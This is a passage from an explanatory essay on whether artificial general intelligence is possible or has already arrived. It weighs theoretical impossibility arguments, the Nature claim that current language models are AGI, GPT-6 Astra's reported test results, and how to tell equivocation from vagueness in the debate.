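Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn anything, however. For any program that always gives a prediction for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, memory or data it has. If learning a sequence means coming to predict it, no program can learn every computable sequence.

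Hassabis's claim is more plausible if learning includes being taught. A person who knows the rules of a programming language can work through any program with a pencil and enough paper. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program if it has enough memory, and nobody thinks this alone makes it intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. They add that equivalence would make little difference, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports this second point. A picture made of 300 dots, each black or white, has $2^{300}$ possible versions, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the answers to a yes-or-no question about these pictures followed no pattern, no brain or computer could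 store them all.

The limit applies to every physical system, so it can't show that humans are narrow compared with anything else. People differ from chess engines in the range of useful things they can learn with the time and memory they actually have. Neither appeal to Turing machines measures that range, because a laptop passes Hassabis's test and no physical system passes the one from Goldfeder and colleagues.

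### Would one system fold both proteins and laundry?

Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably use the no-free-lunch theorems to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also put the point in terms of energy, since a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

The other purpose is to argue for specialised AI. Goldfeder and colleagues want one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry, and they say the theorems give reason to expect a specialist to be better at each job. The theorems don't imply this, because they are about all possible functions, and one method can do well on two very different functions, as "repeat" shows. The argument about energy doesn't establish it either, since two jobs are far from infinitely many, and what a system learns for one may help with the other.

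Their better evidence is negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. This does happen, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also help when the tasks have something in common. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the network. They also allow that a combined system might match the specialists if it had separate parts for different jobs and sent each job to the right part. That would still be a single system that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry, which is all that someone hoping for AGI in the human-level sense would need.

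In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes takes this idea further. He mainly objects that Richards talks about a machine as general as a human but seems to picture a fancier version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. If you asked a machine as general as a very competent person to fold proteins and it didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading papers and textbooks and try to invent it.

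Byrnes rewrites Richards's list accordingly. He asks the reader to imagine a system that can build a system for each job on the list, rather than one that can itself fold proteins, manage traffic and make new materials. He then imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years. He asks whether von Neumann could build a state-of-the-art protein folder, and whether he could build a robot traffic guard if he also had a robotics lab and money for technicians. Byrnes answers "maybe" to both questions. He argues that folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but that working out what sort of system would do a job and then building it takes much the same skill in both cases.

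The theorems apply to the builder too. The builder and everything it might build still count as one method, so it can't be good at every possible task. Byrnes's argument doesn't require that, because by "general" he means "not specific" rather than "universal". His reply does weaken Richards's case, because the evidence about transfer concerned what a network can do directly. A network that transfers poorly from conversation to chemistry might still write the software that does the chemistry, just as programmers who could not have beaten Carlsen at chess wrote programs that did.

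This argument proves only a limited amount, because the von Neumann example is a thought experiment and Byrnes says only "maybe". Building a tool also takes time, and a system that needs thirty years to produce a protein-folding tool is not much use to a chemist who needs an answer this week. Byrnes expects that machines will be able to copy themselves, train other AIs to do what they can't, and think perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person. At that speed, thirty years of thought would take less than four months, though experiments and construction would not speed up as much. No theorem confirms these predictions or rules them out.

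### Are human minds too complex to model?

Other writers argue that even AGI in the human-level sense is impossible. They need different premises, because the no-free-lunch theorems allow a machine to do whatever humans do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from their 2022 book. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
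2. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only if it has an adequate mathematical model of that system.
3. Nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
4. So no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean a system whose parts affect one another, whose behaviour depends on context and which keeps evolving instead of settling into a stable state. They say that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that the average from following one case over a long time can differ from the average across many cases at once.

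Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players rises by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and over many rounds a typical player loses about 5% a round. A few very lucky players keep the average up.

This matters for machine learning, they argue, because the usual guarantees assume that a system will be used on cases from the same distribution as its training data. If human life is non-ergodic, the future will keep differing from the past, and good results in training will not guarantee good results later.

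Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantees, but a system can work without a guarantee, and a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. For example, anyone who knows the gamble's two multipliers and their odds has a complete model of it. Landgrebe and Smith say that this example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the third premise, that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of such a system.

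Landgrebe and Smith defend that premise against two objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, so it could represent human behaviour. They reply that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it or that human behaviour is a fixed function in the first place. The second is that the brain is a physical system and that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They do not claim that the mind is more than physical, but they answer that the claim about simulation is a conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they argue, a simulation would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure.

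These are reasonable replies to the two objections, but they do not show that a model is impossible to obtain. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, had already made this point against the book. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot", that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are known and that there could never be any. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim, he says, but support only the weaker one. They compare the stronger claim with the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof. Instead, they cite physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary revolution in mathematics would never happen.

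The 2026 restatement does not close this gap. It still concludes that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but its support for the premise about models is that its authors "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics. It acknowledges that flaws in the tests used to measure AI can't prove its thesis, since a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

Rapaport also denies that AGI would need a perfect model. A self-driving car needs to be only about as safe as human drivers, who have accidents, and a machine that sometimes misses a pun does no worse than many people. People get by with partial knowledge of a complicated world. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when one could build a rocket.

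The more serious problem for Landgrebe and Smith seems to be that the human brain, by their own account, can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Presumably it does so without a complete mathematical model of itself or its surroundings, so they need a separate reason why a machine would need one. Chess programs already beat Carlsen without modelling his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has explicit rules and ordinary life does not, but they also predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Almost any prompt of a few hundred words is such a sequence, and language models handle many of them well.

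### Has anyone proved that learning to be human-like is intractable?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they described as a formal proof that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time or other resources needed to solve it become impractically large as the problem grows. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their reasoning and argues that it contains a basic error.

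Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as they like of what humans do in different situations. From these, the engineer has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance would allow:

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

- $s$ is a situation, and $D_n$ is the distribution that situations of size $n$ come from.
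- $A(s)$ is what the program $A$ does in that situation.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that would be human-like in situation $s$.
- $|B_s|/|B|$ is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is a margin above chance. It may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$.

The engineer's method can fail some of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than the margin is allowed to. If even this modest goal were intractable, learning to match humans would be too.

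The argument that there is no fast way to learn human behaviour relies on a puzzle that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. The solver sees strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which is true. According to the argument, a fast way of learning human behaviour would also solve the puzzle, because one could give the labelled strings to the learner and check whether the program it produced beat chance. So if the puzzle has no fast solution, there can be no fast way to learn human behaviour either.

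Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of $D$ partway through their argument. When they introduce the problem, $D$ stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail completely on the strings in the puzzle, and that would not show that it had failed to learn human behaviour. On Guerzhoy's account, this is equivocation in the strict sense, though the ambiguous term is a mathematical symbol rather than a word. If $D$ means any such distribution throughout, the proof works but shows only that some simple functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew. If $D$ means the distribution of human behaviour throughout, the step from the puzzle to human behaviour fails.

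He tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics depends on human behaviour, so one could use it to "prove" that learning to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. Neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. The same proof would also apply to the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a certain level.

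Hard problems often have easy cases, and the proof does not show whether human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. When people play chess, for example, their moves mostly follow the rules, and this alone excludes a vast number of possible distributions. A learner with a suitable inductive bias could exploit this structure. The no-free-lunch argument also leaves out this structure when it moves from all possible functions to the tasks humans do, although it concerns an average over problems and this proof concerns the worst case.

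A defender could look for parts of human behaviour that really are unlearnable. People can encrypt messages, and no learner could predict the result if the key were secret and missing from its data. Guerzhoy grants this, but says it is neither a natural nor an interesting test of whether a machine is human-like, since another person couldn't predict the encrypted message either. People also tend to carry out complicated procedures with pencil and paper, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps might learn the procedures much more easily.

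To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to reason about it mathematically, and then show that no learner's inductive bias suits it. Guerzhoy allows that researchers may never find a bias good enough for AGI, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved that finding one is impossible.

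## Whether current systems are already AGI

No theorem rules out AGI in the human-level or weak sense, so a machine might already qualify. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that several language models of that year, including ChatGPT and Claude, did. They admitted that these models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but thought the models had the most important parts of AGI. They compared them to the 1945 ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but unlike earlier calculating machines, it could run many kinds of program.

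Their main evidence was breadth. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, but language models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many different jobs with text, handle images, and translate between dozens of languages. They could also pick up new tasks, including ones their designers never thought of, from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. One of the essay's examples is finding "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut".

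The claim that current systems are already AGI is mostly about AGI in the weak sense. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, so a system can be general and still have a lot of room to improve. In one passage they go further and say that the models "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as someone can put it into words and measure the results. That would cover a lot of desk work, but it fits poorly with their point that a person who passes a law or medical exam can usually do much that the exam didn't test, while a model often can't, because its training may have focused on the kinds of question in that exam.

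Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains much broader abilities by mastering it. To predict the next word of a text well, a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that language is less tied to other abilities in people. Someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still be able to do maths, play chess and compose music.

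### What is the argument in *Nature*?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a stronger claim in February 2026. The four of them work in philosophy, linguistics, AI and data science at the University of California San Diego, and their article appeared as a comment in the journal *Nature*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
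2. Individual humans have general intelligence.
3. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour, and they should judge machines in the same way.
4. The behaviour of current language models is at least as good as the behaviour that people accept as evidence in humans.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues start from the first premise, which they call a common informal definition. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their explanation that the abilities must have both breadth, covering fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each field. Chen and colleagues don't give an exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on the clear cases of humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators,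 which don't.

Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, lists four things that the article says general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own subjects. It doesn't require mastery of every task, since nobody has that, so the article is not about AGI in the strong sense. A system also doesn't have to work like a human brain or be better than humans.

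LeCun denies the second premise, that humans have general intelligence, though it sounds obvious. Chen and colleagues call his view coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in the comments at Daily Nous. That is a weak reason, given how prominent LeCun is in AI. Easwaran doubts their suggestion that Alan Turing would have shared their assumption, because Turing's 1950 paper is about whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. Still, if LeCun is right, that would not weaken their case much. Speaking of large language models (LLMs), Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". LeCun could accept that comparison and conclude that neither humans nor LLMs have general intelligence.

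Vannacci points out in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that the third premise appeals to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. If a stranger answers hard questions, learns a new card game and works out why your bicycle is making a noise, the best explanation is that the stranger is intelligent, and people accept it without first looking inside the stranger's head.

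For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In Turing's test, judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person. Another group at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they took the actual humans for humans.
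- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it and the rest still count as intelligent.

### Do they defend the human-level sense?

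Chen and colleagues defend AGI in the human-level sense, with one person as the standard. Their definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and their title refers to human-level intelligence. They also require more depth than the weak sense does.

Their evidence doesn't cover everything in their definition, however. Olympiad problems, exam questions and conversations are short tasks set by someone else. Cognitive tasks also include running a project for months and gradually learning a job by doing it, and a good exam result is only indirect evidence of the ability to do these.

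As Chen and colleagues can point out, we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this, but we do so because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do doctoral-level physics can almost certainly keep a diary and notice when a plan isn't working. The same inference is less safe for a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and argue against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence. Treating people and machines equally may therefore require different tests for each.

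*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which many people take to mean something close to superintelligence, like a robot in a film. Chen and colleagues do distinguish their claim from superintelligence, so the change of words doesn't invalidate their argument. But a reader who knows AGI from films could believe they are arguing for much more than they are. The post also calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title could be yes for some abilities and no for others.

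### How strong are their replies to objections?

A common objection is that language models "hallucinate", or state false things with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often state those confidently too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single kind of error disqualifies a system, but it is less convincing on whether a model can do a person's work. A commenter at Daily Nous said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, so you could check whether their mistakes occur there, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable.

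Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is right for skills a system already has, but the human-level sense also includes tasks a system can learn, and for those the speed of learning matters. If an employer changes its software, a new employee who needs a million examples to learn the new program will never catch up.

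Some critics say that AI must have goals of its own. Chen and colleagues reply by comparing current models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. They acknowledge that even AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on a computer, usually start only when a user gives them a task. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this reply too quick, since one could reasonably hold that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations. In the human-level sense, this objection matters to the extent that the work depends on forming new goals. Most employees also work on tasks that others give them, but they are expected to notice problems that nobody mentioned.

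The reply about bodies is the easiest to challenge. Chen and colleagues say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could only communicate by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They attribute the demand for a body to "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story finds this puzzling, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do. If movement is a core human cognitive ability, as Story thinks, the alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence in their sense. Conner similarly accuses them of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence".

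In the passage that Conner quotes, Chen and colleagues shift from saying that people would ascribe "intelligence" to the alien to concluding that motor abilities are separable from "general intelligence". The argument can still work if "cognitive tasks" excludes physical movement, because an alien that gave the right answer to any question could then do most cognitive tasks, and would be general as well as intelligent. Chen and colleagues would have to state this exclusion in their definition, though, and their conclusion would then cover only mental work, so a machine could meet the definition and still be unable to cook dinner.

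### Does it matter how the answers come about?

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in reply, that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so when a person behaves intelligently, no other explanation is available. But a language model's makers know that it works by statistical optimisation of next-token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what models do. To establish AGI, someone would have to find cognitive behaviour that this mechanism could not fully account for.

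But explaining how a system does something doesn't show that it can't do it. The code of a chess program accounts for every move it makes, and the program still plays chess well. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour entirely in terms of brain cells, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. Yet no computer whose mechanism was known could pass the proposed test, since everything a computer does results from its mechanism. Next-token prediction is also too general to explain how a particular model finds the mistake in a proof. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

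Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a better case for looking beyond behaviour. A large enough look-up table, storing an answer to every possible input, could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin points out that a quick look is normally enough to identify a real apple, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation apples. Engineers have similarly spent years building systems that produce human-like text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from one of those systems than from a person.

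Feser thinks that no behaviour would be enough to show that a computer is intelligent. He says that a computer's methods can produce only the appearance of intelligence, just as a stage magician's methods can produce only the appearance of magic, however good the show. On this view, computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. A reader asked in the comments whether this meant there was anything in particular that a computer could never do.

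That question bears on whether language models are intelligent, but not on whether they are AGI in the human-level sense. Chen and colleagues say that the models are intelligent, so they need an answer to Maudlin and Feser. The human-level sense is about which tasks a system can do, and a simulated accountant that kept the books correctly would count. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig took this position in 2023. They wrote that critics shouldn't also require a particular design from a system that passes a good test, and that critics should improve the test if it isn't good enough.

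Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also dispute what current models can do in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. Developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident.

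They are right that benchmark results can overstate what a system can do elsewhere. Their account of the term's history is less convincing. One of their two main examples of the original meaning is Legg and Hutter's measure, which sets no score at which a system becomes AGI. That measure also depends only on the rewards an agent gets, so it can't support their other argument, that the underlying process matters as well as behaviour. The definition that Chen and colleagues start from isn't obviously weaker than the older ones, since Goertzel and Pennachin's book was also about AI at the human level and beyond.

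Newer work may make part of their evidence out of date. They say that AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems were open only because few people had worked on them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. If the proof is correct, it is the kind of discovery that Chen and colleagues place at their superhuman level. It would show great depth in mathematics, but not that either model could do most other human work.

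### What did Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang claim?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The AGI Society quotes him as saying in another interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a "spiritual" concept.

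In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) takes Brockman's remarks about an era as a historical claim, not a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of later ones, but it still began the smartphone era. Astra could likewise begin an AGI era without having every ability that people associate with AGI. Bauschard notes that this makes the claim hard to disprove. The claim also differs from "Astra is AGI", which Brockman came closer to saying in the other interview.

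Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. Three days after the release, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Huang had made a similar announcement in March of that year, saying that "AGI has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to TechSpot, he then cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

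The AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Huang sells chips, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make him wrong. He is right in the weak sense of AGI, but AGI in that sense had arrived years before Astra. The announcement is news only if Astra is AGI in a more demanding sense, most obviously the human-level one.

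### What do GPT-6 Astra's test results show?

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. It says there is no generally accepted test for AGI. For some of the older proposals, including Turing's, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The table gives four of the more recent results.

| Test | Astra's score | Bearing on the weak sense | Bearing on the human-level sense |
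|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | Shows that it can handle unfamiliar tasks | Evidence that it can learn some new tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Little, since it covers one subject | Shows great depth in mathematics |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Adds computer use to its range | Evidence about one part of office work |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | Adds to its range, despite the low score | Suggests that its practical skills are uneven |

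None of these scores bears on the strong sense, because no finite set of tests could show that a system does well at every possible task. The scores also aren't percentages of a human's ability. Without knowing how well people do on AutomationBench, for example, one can't tell whether 41.4% is below the human level.

ARC-AGI-3 is the test most relevant to learning. It consists of small interactive environments with no instructions in words. The system has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment responds, and then plan its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels.

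The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model what is happening in a test and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. As Bauschard says, people rely on notebooks and calculators, so it isn't obvious that an AI should have to do without such help. The lower score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do when it keeps track of its earlier thinking, as a person taking the test would.

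Even the higher score doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Any such gaps would count against the human-level sense only if there were many of them or they mattered for a lot of tasks, since "almost all" allows some exceptions.

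Two researchers who were working on AGI long before the companies adopted the term gave Musser other objections. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason much better. This is reasonable to want, but the human-level sense doesn't require it. A machine that learned everything inefficiently but could do a person's work would still qualify.

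Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is compatible with AGI in the human-level sense, because a machine can match people without doing anything new. Showing that Astra falls short would require finding things that Goertzel can do and Astra can't, and creative work may be one of them. Huxiu describes a related limit. In unfamiliar environments, Astra invented its own notation to keep track of what it had found, but it discarded the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks, whereas people often get better at a job by keeping what worked last time.

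### Would the Marcus-Brundage tasks settle it?

When Huang made his announcement, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he had already agreed on with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet in December 2024 about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They sorted the tasks by the human ability required:

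- **Ordinary adults (four tasks):** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without making things up, and learn a new video game within hours.
- **Experts (two tasks):** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most capable people (four tasks):** write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays, make Nobel-quality discoveries, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

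Marcus and Brundage's threshold is higher than the abilities of one ordinary adult. A system that could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would complete only six, so it would need two from the last group to reach eight. Forrester, a research and consulting company, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold is low in another respect, because it excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage also allow some tailoring of a system to each task, using about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

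Success at eight tasks would therefore be strong evidence for breadth and depth in mental work, but failure would show much less. An AI that could do the first six tasks and none in the last group would lose the bet, and nearly all people would fail by the same standard. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about checkable proofs, but a single proof isn't enough to complete it. A clarification to the bet suggests requiring a system to succeed on all 20 papers in a test drawn from different areas of mathematics.

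The Navier–Stokes work also shows why it matters which system is being assessed. A more capable OpenAI model produced the proposed proof, and Astra checked it. The AGI Society warns that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the Leiter Reports discussion of the *Nature* article, went further and asked what the "it" is that is supposed to be intelligent, since it could be a conversation, a model, or all the computing together. For the human-level sense, a practical answer is to count whatever someone can give a job to. If Astra can pass work to other models without help, their abilities count too, as Byrnes argued about a machine that downloads AlphaFold.

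### Can current models do a person's job?

Tests with short, well-defined tasks can miss problems that appear in longer work. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only for 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would accept either rate for routine work. Huxiu also describes a small San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so a single case proves little, but the reported mistakes were basic.

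A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried a more direct test by giving AI systems parts of their own job. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Code had to copy an interactive website for a complicated economic model. The site it produced ran but was unusable because it had factual errors and missing parts. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing this properly on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

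Trials like this bear directly on the human-level sense, because the tasks come from a real job and the person judging the results knows what good work looks like. The researcher judged the output by whether they would use it in practice. But they said they could have done a lot more to improve the AI's performance, so the website may have been unusable partly because of how they set up the task.

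Even a clear failure wouldn't show that a model is less capable than an ordinary adult, since most people couldn't build that website on their first day either. But many of them could learn to over a year or two, and the human-level sense of AGI includes that ability to learn. A fair comparison would train both a person and a model on the job and measure how much each improved.

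## Telling equivocation from vagueness and changed standards

People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived, or ever could, without equivocating. They may mean different things by the term, draw its vague boundary in different places, or have changed their minds about what a machine must do to qualify. The table separates five patterns that are easy to confuse.

| Pattern | What happens | What would show it |
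|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | One speaker changes the sense of a word within a single argument | The argument fails once someone writes the sense beside each use |
| Talking past each other | Two speakers use the word in different senses | Each accepts the other's claim after learning what it means |
| Vague boundary | The speakers share a sense, but it has no exact cut-off | They agree on all the facts about a borderline case and still classify it differently |
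| Raised standard | Someone asks for more after a machine meets the old standard | A record of what that person asked for before |
| Motte and bailey | Someone makes a bold claim, defends a safer one under challenge, then goes back to the bold one | Statements from before, during and after the challenge |

### Equivocation and changes of mind

Guerzhoy accuses van Rooij and colleagues of equivocating in an argument about AGI by changing the meaning of a symbol partway through their proof. Readers can check the charge because the whole argument is in print.

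Remarks in interviews are harder to judge because they rarely contain a complete argument. On the *Big Technology Podcast*, Altman said that "we never defined" AGI and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central quotes him as adding "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and reports him saying that this hadn't changed the world much, though it would in the long term. All of this could be true of AGI in the weak sense. It would be equivocation to conclude that machines able to do everything people do would also change little, but Altman didn't draw that conclusion.

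He had given a different verdict in January 2025, when he wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's models had improved in the meantime, so he may have changed his verdict without changing what he meant by AGI. But without a definition, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to better models rather than a new meaning.

### Different senses and blurry edges

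Two people can contradict each other in words without either reasoning badly. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", while Bach, in the same article, sets a far higher standard for AGI. They could still agree completely about what today's models can do.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives a more extreme example. Three people may think they are discussing the same thing when one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including its consciousness.

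Vagueness differs from equivocation because it can remain after everyone has agreed on a sense. Two people may both use AGI in the human-level sense, know exactly which tasks a model can do, and still disagree about whether those are "almost all" of the tasks humans can do. Altman expected this kind of disagreement in 2024. According to Scientific American, he told an interviewer that AGI no longer seemed to him like a moment in time, and that the two of them would probably not agree on "the month or even the year" it arrived. If they also had different definitions in mind, their disagreement would come from both the vagueness and the difference in definitions.

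A vague word can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not.

### What is a motte and bailey?

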